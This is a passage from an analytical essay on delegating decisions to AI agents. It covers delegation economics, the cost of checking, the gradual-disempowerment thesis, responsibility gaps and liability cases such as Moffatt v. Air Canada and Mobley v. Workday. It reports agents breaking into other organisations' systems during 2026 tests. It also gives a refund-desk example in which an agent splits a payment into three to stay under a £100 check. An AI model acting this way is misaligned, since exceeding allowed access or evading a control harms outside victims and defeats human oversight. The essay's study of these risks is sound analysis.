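Tracking is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. A finance manager may want fewer refunds while the law entitles a customer to one, and an agent can't follow both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restrict the condition to relevant moral reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons those are. Tracing is hard to apply when the necessary knowledge is divided among several people. The engineer who understands the model may know nothing about warranty law, and the clerk who knows the law may not be able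 to predict when the model will misread a photograph.

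## Why do institutions give agents the lead, and do they take it back?

Institutions give agents the lead mainly to save people's time. As an agent makes fewer mistakes, it becomes harder to justify having a person decide or check each case. Economists studied a similar choice, whether a boss or a subordinate should decide, long before AI agents existed. Their models also explain when it is better to keep a person in charge.

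### Why a superior might hold back

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior leaves real authority with her subordinate. In the model, her right to overrule him also affects how willing he is to find things out.

The subordinate investigates projects in the hope of getting his own favourite, worth $b$ to him, but his research matters only if the superior is uninformed, which happens with probability $1-E$. He therefore raises his chance of being informed, $e$, until the cost of a little more effort, $g_A'(e)$, equals the expected gain:

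$$g_A'(e) = (1-E)\,b$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.8 and the marginal cost of effort is $e$. The subordinate chooses $e = 0.72$ if the superior is informed 10% of the time, but only 0.40 if she is informed half the time.

The superior can restore some of her subordinate's effort by giving him formal authority. Her favourite project is worth a fraction $\beta$ of $b$ to him. He now has to settle for it only when he finds nothing himself, so the right-hand side becomes $(1-\beta E)\,b$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a superior who is informed half the time, his effort rises from 0.40 to 0.60. But she can no longer impose her choice when both are informed.

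Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should keep decisions she already knows well from experience, since a subordinate's research would add little, and decisions that matter much more to her than to him. They observe that companies often let divisions handle purchasing and manufacturing but keep advertising and union negotiations at headquarters, because these affect the whole firm.

A firm doesn't need to give an AI agent the lead to motivate it, because an agent doesn't lose interest when someone overrules it. But the agent may affect how hard the people beside it work.

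### When a better AI makes people try less

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to a firm with one worker and one AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability $E$, without effort, and otherwise finds nothing. The worker finds his own favourite option with probability $e$, which depends on how hard he tries. The firm gives one of them the right to decide. If the one with that right finds nothing, it accepts the other's proposal.

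Let the best option be worth $B$ to the firm and the worker's favourite $\alpha B$. The firm's payoff is then

$$u_{\text{AI decides}} = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

$$u_{\text{worker decides}} = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB$$

The two rules above also apply when an AI takes the superior's place. The worker makes less effort when the AI decides, and also makes less effort as the AI improves, no matter which of them decides. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

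An invented example for the refund desk shows how much this can matter. The best decision is worth 100 to the shop, and the clerk's favourite is worth 90. The clerk's payoffs and effort costs are the same as above, so the clerk's effort is $0.8(1-E)$ if the agent decides and $0.8(1-0.5E)$ if the clerk does.

| How often the agent finds the best decision | Clerk's effort, agent decides | Value to the shop | Clerk's effort, clerk decides | Value to the shop |
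|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 72.0 | 0.80 | 72.0 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 66.1 | 0.72 | 70.4 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 65.9 | 0.64 | 72.0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 71.5 | 0.56 | 76.8 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 82.9 | 0.48 | 84.8 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 95.2 | 0.42 | 92.9 |

If the shop lets a mediocre agent decide, it does worse than with no agent, because it loses more from the clerk's reduced effort than it gains from the agent's answers. Keeping the clerk in charge is better until the agent is very good. In the general model, the AI should always decide once $E$ is at least as high as $\alpha$.

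The same reasoning can lead a firm to keep its AI less accurate than it could be. If the firm can only improve the AI from finding the answer 40% of the time to 50%, it may lose more from reduced human effort than it gains from the extra accuracy. Athey and colleagues call a deliberately weaker system "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", whose suggestions are particularly unwelcome to the worker. A clerk who expects the agent to propose settlements that lead to angry phone calls will try harder to find a better settlement first. This helps the firm only if the bad suggestions hurt the worker much more than the firm.

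Athey and colleagues derive these results from a model and do not test them on data. The model also leaves out the saving in wages, which is often the reason for buying the agent. At 60% accuracy, the shop in the example gets 76.8 with the clerk in charge and 60 with the agent alone, so it gains by dismissing the clerk if employing one costs more than 16.8 on the same scale. Making the AI worse is also a roundabout way to keep people alert. Athey, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), says organisations need to change how they motivate people whose jobs AI partly does. A shop could, for instance, pay clerks a bonus for each error they catch.

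### When checking stops paying

A firm may also stop checking simply because the agent has improved. Suppose each wrong decision costs a firm 1,000, and a check costs 20 and catches 70% of errors. If the agent errs with probability $p$, a check saves $0.7 \times 1{,}000 \times p$ on average, so it is worth its cost only if

$$p > \frac{20}{0.7 \times 1{,}000} \approx 2.9\%$$

| Agent's error rate | Cost per decision with checks | Cost per decision without checks | What the firm does | Decisions that end wrong |
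|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 + 15 = 35 | 50 | Checks | 1.5% |
| 2% | 20 + 6 = 26 | 20 | Stops checking | 2% |

The agent now makes fewer than half as many errors, but a third more wrong decisions get through because the firm no longer checks them. Dropping the check is still reasonable, since the firm's total cost per decision falls from 35 to 20, but it also gives the agent the lead.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the share of errors reviewers catch as on the error rate. If tired reviewers catch only 40% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%, so institutions have a good reason to drop oversight when it is done poorly.

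Whether a firm checks an agent's decisions also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose customers bear half of the 1,000 cost of each error, in time or money that the firm never refunds. The firm then counts only 500 per error and stops checking when the error rate is below 5.7%. At an error rate of 5%, not checking would save the firm 2.5 per decision (25 instead of 27.5) but raise the total cost to the firm and its customers from 35 to 50.

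A firm that stops checking altogether no longer learns how often the agent is wrong, so the error rate could return to 5% after a software update without anyone noticing. Checking a random 5% of decisions would cost an average of only 1 per decision. With 10,000 decisions a month, reviewers would check 500 and find about seven errors if the agent's error rate was 2%, and about 17 if it was 5%.

### The delegation-verification game

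Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to ask what happens when many people choose at once how to use AI. In the main game, only the people who use AI are players. Each can use it responsibly, checking its output when necessary, or delegate, which means accepting whatever looks good enough.

Hila describes five ways of working with AI, from rebuilding every argument oneself to accepting answers by default. People move between them depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how tiresome they find checking. Someone who mainly wants to produce a lot may come to accept everything, because when answers are fluent they miss the mistakes that would have made them reconsider. More cautious users may end up checking only what matters most.

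For two players, Hila assumes payoffs in the order $T > R > P > S$. A player gets $T$ for delegating while the other is responsible, $R$ if both are responsible, $P$ if both delegate, and $S$ for being responsible alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate, although both would be better off if both were responsible.

The checking example can produce exactly this game, though the paper gives no figures. Suppose two firms use each other's reports, both firms' agents err 5% of the time, and every error costs each firm 500, whichever firm made it. The table shows the first firm's cost per decision.

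| | Other firm checks | Other firm doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| First firm checks | 35 | 52.5 |
| First firm doesn't check | 32.5 | 50 |

Each firm saves 2.5 by dropping its checks, whatever the other does, but when both drop them, each pays 50 instead of 35. If each firm bore the full cost of its own errors, checking would cost it 35 and not checking 50, so the dilemma would disappear. Delegation is therefore a collective trap only if enough of the harm falls on others, which Hila assumes in ordering the payoffs.

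In a second game, members of a small group choose whether to disclose their use of AI and record where their material came from. Each member does best by doing what the others do, so "everyone discloses" and "nobody discloses" are both stable, though everyone prefers the first. Members who can talk to each other may be able to agree to disclose, and none would then gain by breaking the agreement, as they would in the prisoner's dilemma.

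Hila describes three equilibria that a population could reach. In "delegation lock-in", careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with people who don't check. In "stratified assurance", a minority keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions change the payoffs with audits, disclosure rules and penalties.

Lock-in follows from a formula for the benefit of a way of working, $A$, that $n_A$ people have adopted:

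$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

$P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort they take, and $r$ is the gain from each additional person working the same way. Hila assumes that beyond some level of adoption, quality falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output. Suppose the first term has fallen to 6 among 100 users and $r$ is 0.1, so each user gets 16. A more careful method with a first term of 12 would give each of them 22 if all 100 switched, but someone who switched alone would get only about 12, so nobody switches.

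Given the assumed payoffs, both players delegate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The rest is less certain. Hila assumes the order of the payoffs, the ways people change strategy and the fall in quality, and does not prove a new theorem or run a simulation. Hila also cites research by Robert Axelrod and Elinor Ostrom in which people or programs that met repeatedly learned to cooperate. Similarly, two firms that exchange reports every week could refuse to accept unchecked ones.

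### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much larger version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would gradually stop depending on human work.

People influence institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil-rich "rentier states", which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to give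 them a say.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human administrators or soldiers would fear falling behind its rivals. Remedies in one area could also create weakness in another. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would depend on it for income while it depended less on them. People might keep their formal authority as voters and shareholders while real authority passed to systems they could neither understand nor replace. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be "effectively irreversible".

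Wilbin reports that Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares it to the decline of the English monarchy and aristocracy. Kings went from absolute power to being figureheads, and landowners with every political connection mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison shows how formal rank can outlast real power, but the transition was hardly gradual or peaceful. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649.

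Critics have challenged several steps of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose their wealth if AI-run companies kept earning profits for them. The commenter thinks power is more likely to end up with a few people than with no one. That would still leave most people powerless, but it would call for different remedies, such as limits on ownership or on governments' use of AI.

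Another objection is that AI systems that really did what their users wanted would warn them of the danger and help them prevent it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which shares an author with the paper, replies that even perfectly loyal assistants might not solve collective problems. If several communities in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace or might find cleverer ways to threaten each other, and the author is unsure which. In Hila's game too, advice that is good for each player separately can leave both worse off.

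*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions is bad, arguing that people can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to give control to a better-motivated AI could be a serious mistake. The post gives a personal estimate that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appeared, though this depends on whether they would still have the means to do so.

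In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and treats people as onlookers who never organise, resist or change course. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes in creative industries over the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

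This is a good objection to the claim that decline will be smooth and worldwide. It is weaker against the claim that decline could happen at all, since Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider unrest, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down, and would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Whether resistance works would then depend partly on whether it comes before the state stops needing people.

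### Delegation that people reversed

Institutions sometimes take the lead back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of customer-service staff. The next year its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The reversal was partial, because Klarna kept the assistant. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot and planned to cut 45 jobs, but abandoned the cuts in 2025 when the staff union challenged them.

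Both companies could reverse course because they could still find people who knew how to do the work. Poor service pushed Klarna to do so, and a union able to contest the cuts pushed the bank. The companies mainly lost the wage savings they had hoped for, and they suffered some embarrassment.

In 2026 OpenAI suspended part of its training, and Anthropic suspended some security tests and its riskier training, after agents got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies ran the agents themselves and could stop them without anyone's permission. They also had a strong reason to act because the incidents had outside victims. They lost research time while competitors carried on, and some of the pauses lasted only weeks. The companies stopped the agents for a time but, unlike Klarna, didn't give the agents' work back to people.

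An institution that isn't harmed by its own mistakes may take back the lead only when outsiders force it to. Australia's government gave up Robodebt's income averaging only when a welfare recipient took it to court, and it then had to refund or cancel years of debts.

Aghion and Tirole call such arrangements "contingent delegation". The superior lets the subordinate act without prior approval but can later take back authority, as when a legislature impeaches a president. Because intervening has its own drawbacks, the superior does so only if leaving the subordinate in charge would be worse. This would explain why reversals tend to follow a scandal or an obvious failure, while small, steady losses continue.

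The cost of intervening can also rise after the handover. If the firm with 10,000 decisions a month dismissed its reviewers when the agent's error rate fell to 2%, it might later have to spend 1.2 million to hire and train new ones. Recovering that within a year would add 10 to the cost of each of 120,000 checks, so a check would have to save more than 30 instead of 20. The firm would then bring checks back only if the error rate rose above 4.3%, although it would have kept them at anything above 2.9%. Between those two rates, a firm using the same agent would check its decisions only if it still had its reviewers.

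So delegation can keep growing and still be reversible, but each time a firm loses staff or skills, it will put up with a wider range of errors. These reversals all took place in institutions that still depended on workers, customers or voters, so they don't test the claim about a world that no longer needs human work. They do show that some firms can still pull back despite competition. A firm could estimate how hard it would be to take back the lead by having its staff run the refund desk without the agent for a day and recording which claims they could no longer settle.

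## Who answers for the outcome when the lead has moved?

When an agent causes harm, the question of who is responsible can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame, who must explain it or who pays, and the answers can differ. At Knight Capital, a technician who missed a server and a router that kept trading both helped cause the loss. The regulator blamed the firm's poor controls, and the firm had to explain itself and bear the loss. When the lead moves between a person and an agent, the blame often moves too, but the firm usually still pays.

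### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People normally hold someone responsible only for what that person could control. A machine's manual gives the user control by explaining what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

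Matthias imagines a lift that learns by trial and error how to serve an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff did nothing wrong. The maker can say that the lift changed its own settings after installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. A machine that learns by trial and error must sometimes err, so the delay isn't a defect either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine to answer for the harm.

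Matthias's argument can apply even to a refund agent that does not learn from the claims it handles, because its response to an unusual claim can still be hard to predict.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are several gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | A car with automated driving crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
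| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | Decisions once made by case officers depend on programmers at a private contractor |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern |

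Matthias described only the culpability gap. None of the four gaps requires a machine that learns. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic, yet it left a gap in public accountability because its letters omitted the compliance division's phone number. Closing one gap can leave another open. For example, a shop that compensates every customer its agent harms may still be unable to explain the agent's decisions.

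Some philosophers think the culpability gap is nothing new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 paper in which Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse even when its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is over what it means for AI.

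Peter Königs (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but argues that they needn't worry us much. He holds that an engineer whose carelessness leads to harm is to blame, however autonomously the machine acted. On his view, gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and people still have a reason to take care. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) summarises and disputes his case.

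Champagne objects that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so nobody can consistently accept that gaps exist yet be indifferent to them. He adds that the maker of a truly autonomous machine has no control over what it does, so blaming the maker's carelessness would be a mistake.

But even if gaps are bad by definition, they may be rare or minor, and Königs's claim is about how much they should worry us. Champagne's point about autonomy also assumes a machine with something like free will. A shop chooses its refund agent's model, instructions and payment limit, all of which affect how often the agent pays the wrong person. For such agents, Königs has the better argument, provided someone can establish whether the shop was careless.

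Part of this disagreement is older than AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that it depends on how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility. People who think responsibility requires someone it is fair to resent will find more gaps than people who think it mainly requires an explanation.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described a similar problem in government, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains that punishing individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members alike, however much each contributed.

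Thompson thinks investigators can still hold individuals responsible more often than they do. He asks whether someone's action or failure to act was a cause of the harm, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often say that someone else would have done it if they hadn't, but that would excuse everyone involved. Thompson therefore asks whether the action would have been necessary for the harm if no one else had done enough to cause it. If two clerks both approve a bad refund and either approval would have been enough, each approval counts as a cause because it would have been necessary without the other.

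Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. This standard would narrow Matthias's gap considerably. The lift's maker couldn't have predicted that day's delay, but it knew that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes keep people waiting, and it could have set a maximum wait.

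An AI agent adds a participant that can cause harm but can't deserve blame. Using one may also divide the relevant knowledge among several companies. If one company trained the model, another built the refund software and the shop wrote the instructions, each may know too little to foresee the error. But an agent can also reduce the number of participants. If it replaces six clerks and keeps a complete record, an investigator may find the faulty step sooner by reading the record than by interviewing all six.

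Thompson thinks that even when investigators give everyone a fair share of the blame, the harm can be greater than all the shares together. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that responsibility can't always be divided among a group's members. Thompson therefore proposes that organisations make particular people responsible for finding and correcting flaws in how the work is organised. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but the people who know most about an organisation often depend on it. Thompson admits that his remedy adds more people when the problem is that too many are already involved, but the overseers would have clearly defined duties.

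### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes fill a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator has limited control but takes most of the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In one of her cases, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days, though, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

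In 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The next year they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had already settled with members of the victim's family.

The driver did have some control. Police found evidence that she had been streaming a television programme when she should have been watching the road. But her job required long, uneventful monitoring, which Bainbridge had warned people can't sustain. She deserved some of the blame, and so did the people who had designed the job to rely on one person's attention as a main defence against known software errors.

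Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell mainly on the software. Elish points out that the technician had no way to notice the fault, and that the publicity came after months of investigation. A clerk whose name appears beside every payment she approved is in a worse position than that technician, because she looks as if she was in control even if she had only seconds to check each payment.

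### Why AI agents don't fit the law of agency

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or company, called the principal. The agent's authorized acts generally bind the principal. Employers are also usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves were not at fault.

Neither rule applies directly to software. A legal agent must be a person or an organisation that can agree to act for someone else. Employer liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, such as breaching a duty to take care. Software has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit such a wrong.

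Courts usually treat software as a tool, and what a firm does with it as the firm's own act. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

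A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an agent that acts by itself. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a refund agent that promised a customer money.

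### What California and the European Union have changed

AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, rules out a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the defendant isn't automatically liable, and can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A victim who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless.

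The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. A court can presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also do so if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

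The directive also takes into account a product's ability to keep learning, and makes manufacturers responsible for defects caused by software updates under their control. The maker of Matthias's lift therefore could not escape liability just because the lift had changed its own settings.

But the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, not a purely financial loss, such as one from a missed business meeting or a refund sent to the wrong account. It also places liability mainly on manufacturers, although a firm that substantially modifies a product can count as a manufacturer. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

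### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies hiring software can be liable alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, he says its software rejected him between 80 and 100 times and discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

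Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that Mobley doesn't claim Workday was his prospective employer. In 2024 the judge allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had given it the job of screening applicants. The alleged agent is the company, so nobody has to treat software as a person. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

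In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court saw the use of Workday's recommendation system as a policy common to them all, but Workday could challenge this after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that merely have a discriminatory effect, according to HR Dive. The judge let the claims proceed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* records that in July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal. She had also let claims under California law continue. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the applicants had accused Workday of designing and running the screening tools from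 its California headquarters.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

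Workday's argument resembles that of the credit agency SCHUFA, which said it only supplied scores. The argument's strength depends partly on how employers use the output. Workday's tools may have little real authority if recruiters read every application, but if recruiters never open the lowest-ranked ones, the software has in effect rejected them.

Even if a court decides who pays, applicants may not get an explanation. In June 2026, according to Law360, the judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over data from its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protected it. Applicants may therefore have to look for discrimination in the software's results without seeing what the company found.

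### One refund, three ways to lead

At the refund desk, who answers for the outcome can depend on who has the lead. Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine and the shop owes her £240, but the agent confuses two similar order numbers and sends the money to a stranger.

In the first version, a clerk approved the choice of order, the recipient and the payment. In the second, the agent could make refunds of up to £250 by itself. In the third, its instructions required approval for any refund above £100, but the payment software blocked only single payments above £100, and the agent sent three payments of £80.

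| | Clerk approved each step | Agent acted within its limit | Agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused the loss? | The agent's error and the clerk's approvals | The agent's error and the manager's choice of limit | The agent's error, the split payment and a limit that didn't cover the total |
| Who may be to blame? | The clerk, or whoever set her workload | The manager, if she left out a reasonable check | Whoever designed or tested the limit, or a supplier who hid a known fault |
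| Who inside the firm must explain? | The clerk and her manager | The manager | The manager and whoever set up the payment software |
| Who owes the customer £240? | The shop | The shop | The shop |

The clerk's share of the blame depends on how much control she had. If the screen showed two different names and she had two minutes to compare them, she was probably careless. If she had to approve 800 steps in an eight-hour shift, she had 36 seconds for each, and the manager who set that pace should answer for the error too. Blaming her alone would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

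When the agent acted within its limit, a test from US negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand, can help to decide whether the manager was careless. It counts leaving out a precaution as careless if

$$B < pL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose the agent sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person, each mistake costs £240, and an automatic comparison of names would catch them all. The comparison would save 24p per refund on average. If it costs 5p, leaving it out was careless. If it costs 50p, it wasn't, and one customer in 1,000 may suffer an error for which nobody is to blame. This is a small culpability gap, but the shop must still pay the customer.

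The £80 payments are harder to judge. If the supplier had warned the shop that agents sometimes split payments to get round a limit, the shop should have capped the total for each order. If nobody had seen this before, there may be no one to blame the first time, but later cases would be hard to call unforeseeable.

In all three versions the shop owes the £240, because paying a stranger doesn't settle its debt to the customer. It may be able to recover the money from the stranger, or from the supplier if its contract with the supplier allows it. But suppose the delay also makes the customer miss a rent payment, and she claims a £30 late fee from the shop. If she has to prove carelessness, the result may depend on who led and what the shop could have foreseen. Under AB 316, a Californian shop could not argue that the agent had split the payment autonomously, but it could argue that no one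 could have foreseen it.

### Should the firm that uses the agent always pay?

One solution is to make the organisation that uses an agent liable to anyone its agent harms, whoever had the lead. The organisation chose the agent, set its limits, decided how many people would check it and expected to profit from it. A shop's customer can't see who had the lead, so she would struggle to prove that a particular person was careless. If the shop is always liable, she needs to prove only that its agent harmed her.

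The rule would also stop firms from avoiding payment by changing who leads only on paper. A shop would gain nothing by calling the agent autonomous, or by adding a clerk to approve payments she had no time to review. The shop would have more reason to keep checking the agent, because it could no longer leave part of the cost of errors to its customers.

But the firm that uses an agent may not be able to correct it. A small shop can't retrain a large company's model and may have little power to negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for its faults. A supplier that doesn't pay for faults has less reason to prevent them. A fault in the screening software at issue in *Mobley v. Workday* could affect applicants at hundreds of employers, each of which might see only a few suspicious rejections. If only the employers were liable, Workday would have no direct liability for the pattern,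 even though it is best placed to find it.

A strict rule for agents could also discourage firms from using a safer system. Suppose clerks get 3% of claims wrong, half of those through carelessness, and an agent gets 2% wrong. If the firm pays only for careless human errors but for every error by the agent, it pays on 1.5% of claims with clerks and 2% with the agent. It would have a reason to keep the clerks, even though they harm more customers. The law could avoid this by making firms pay for human and agent errors on the same terms, but that would be a much larger change than a rule about AI.

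Another objection, which Thompson raises against punishing only organisations, is that if the firm always pays, the people inside it may feel that nobody has to answer for anything. But a firm can compensate the customer and still investigate who was careless. The clerk is also less likely to become a scapegoat if blaming her doesn't reduce what the firm owes.

The case for making the firm pay first is strong when it owes the money anyway, as with the refund, or when the harmed person can't see how the firm shared the lead. The case is weaker if the firm can't then claim against a supplier that caused the fault. A better rule would let the customer recover from the shop and the shop recover from the supplier. The shop would then have to show whether the error came from the model or from its own instructions.

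## Can responsibility always be divided among the members?

If a shop pays for an agent's mistake and then claims part of the money back from the supplier, someone has to decide how much the supplier should pay. In *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint first posted in April and revised in June, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents no acceptable division of responsibility exists. The central arithmetic is correct, but it depends on conditions that fail in ordinary cases, including some with no AI.

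### The model

In the model, a collective consists of people, AI agents and the environment they share. An arrow runs from one member to another if the first's output can influence the second's actions. A set of equations gives the probability of each outcome for any combination of actions, so one can calculate how the outcome would change if a single member acted differently.

Suppose one agent at the refund desk scores claims for fraud, a second proposes a payment, and a clerk corrects the proposal. If the fraud agent then adjusts its scores in response to her corrections, the three form a loop of influence. Tibebu and Shemtaga call a loop that contains both people and agents a *mixed cycle*. If her corrections never reach the fraud agent, influence runs in only one direction and there is no loop.

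Each agent has four autonomy scores, but only two of them affect the theorem. *Executive autonomy*, $\alpha^X$, is the weight of the agent's own policy in what it does. If $\pi_h$ is the policy its human supervisor would follow and $\pi_g$ is the agent's own, the agent acts according to the mixture

$$\omega = (1-\alpha^X)\,\pi_h + \alpha^X\,\pi_g$$

With $\alpha^X = 0.3$, the agent follows the supervisor's policy 70% of the time and its own policy the rest of the time.

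*Epistemic autonomy*, $\alpha^E$, is how far the agent forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor:

$$\alpha^E = 1 - \frac{I(B_a;B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

Here $H(B_a)$ is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, and $I(B_a;B_h)$ is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if the two are independent.

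The product $\alpha^X\alpha^E$ represents the part of the agent's behaviour that is its own and also comes from beliefs the supervisor can't see. The theorem uses the lowest such product among the agents in loops with people, which I write as $\Lambda$.

Executive autonomy is different from having the lead. An agent that pays every claim by itself, exactly as the clerk would have, has the lead throughout, but its executive autonomy is zero.

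### Four conditions for a fair division

Let $\rho_i$ be member $i$'s share of the responsibility for a type of outcome. Let $\kappa_i$ be the probability of that outcome, given what the member did and knew at the time. Tibebu and Shemtaga require a legitimate division to meet four conditions, or axioms, for every type of outcome.

| Axiom | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | $\rho_i > 0$ only if $i$ has a causal effect | A member bears a share only if acting differently would have changed the probability of the outcome |
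| Foreseeability | $\rho_i \leq \kappa_i$ | A member's share can't exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome |
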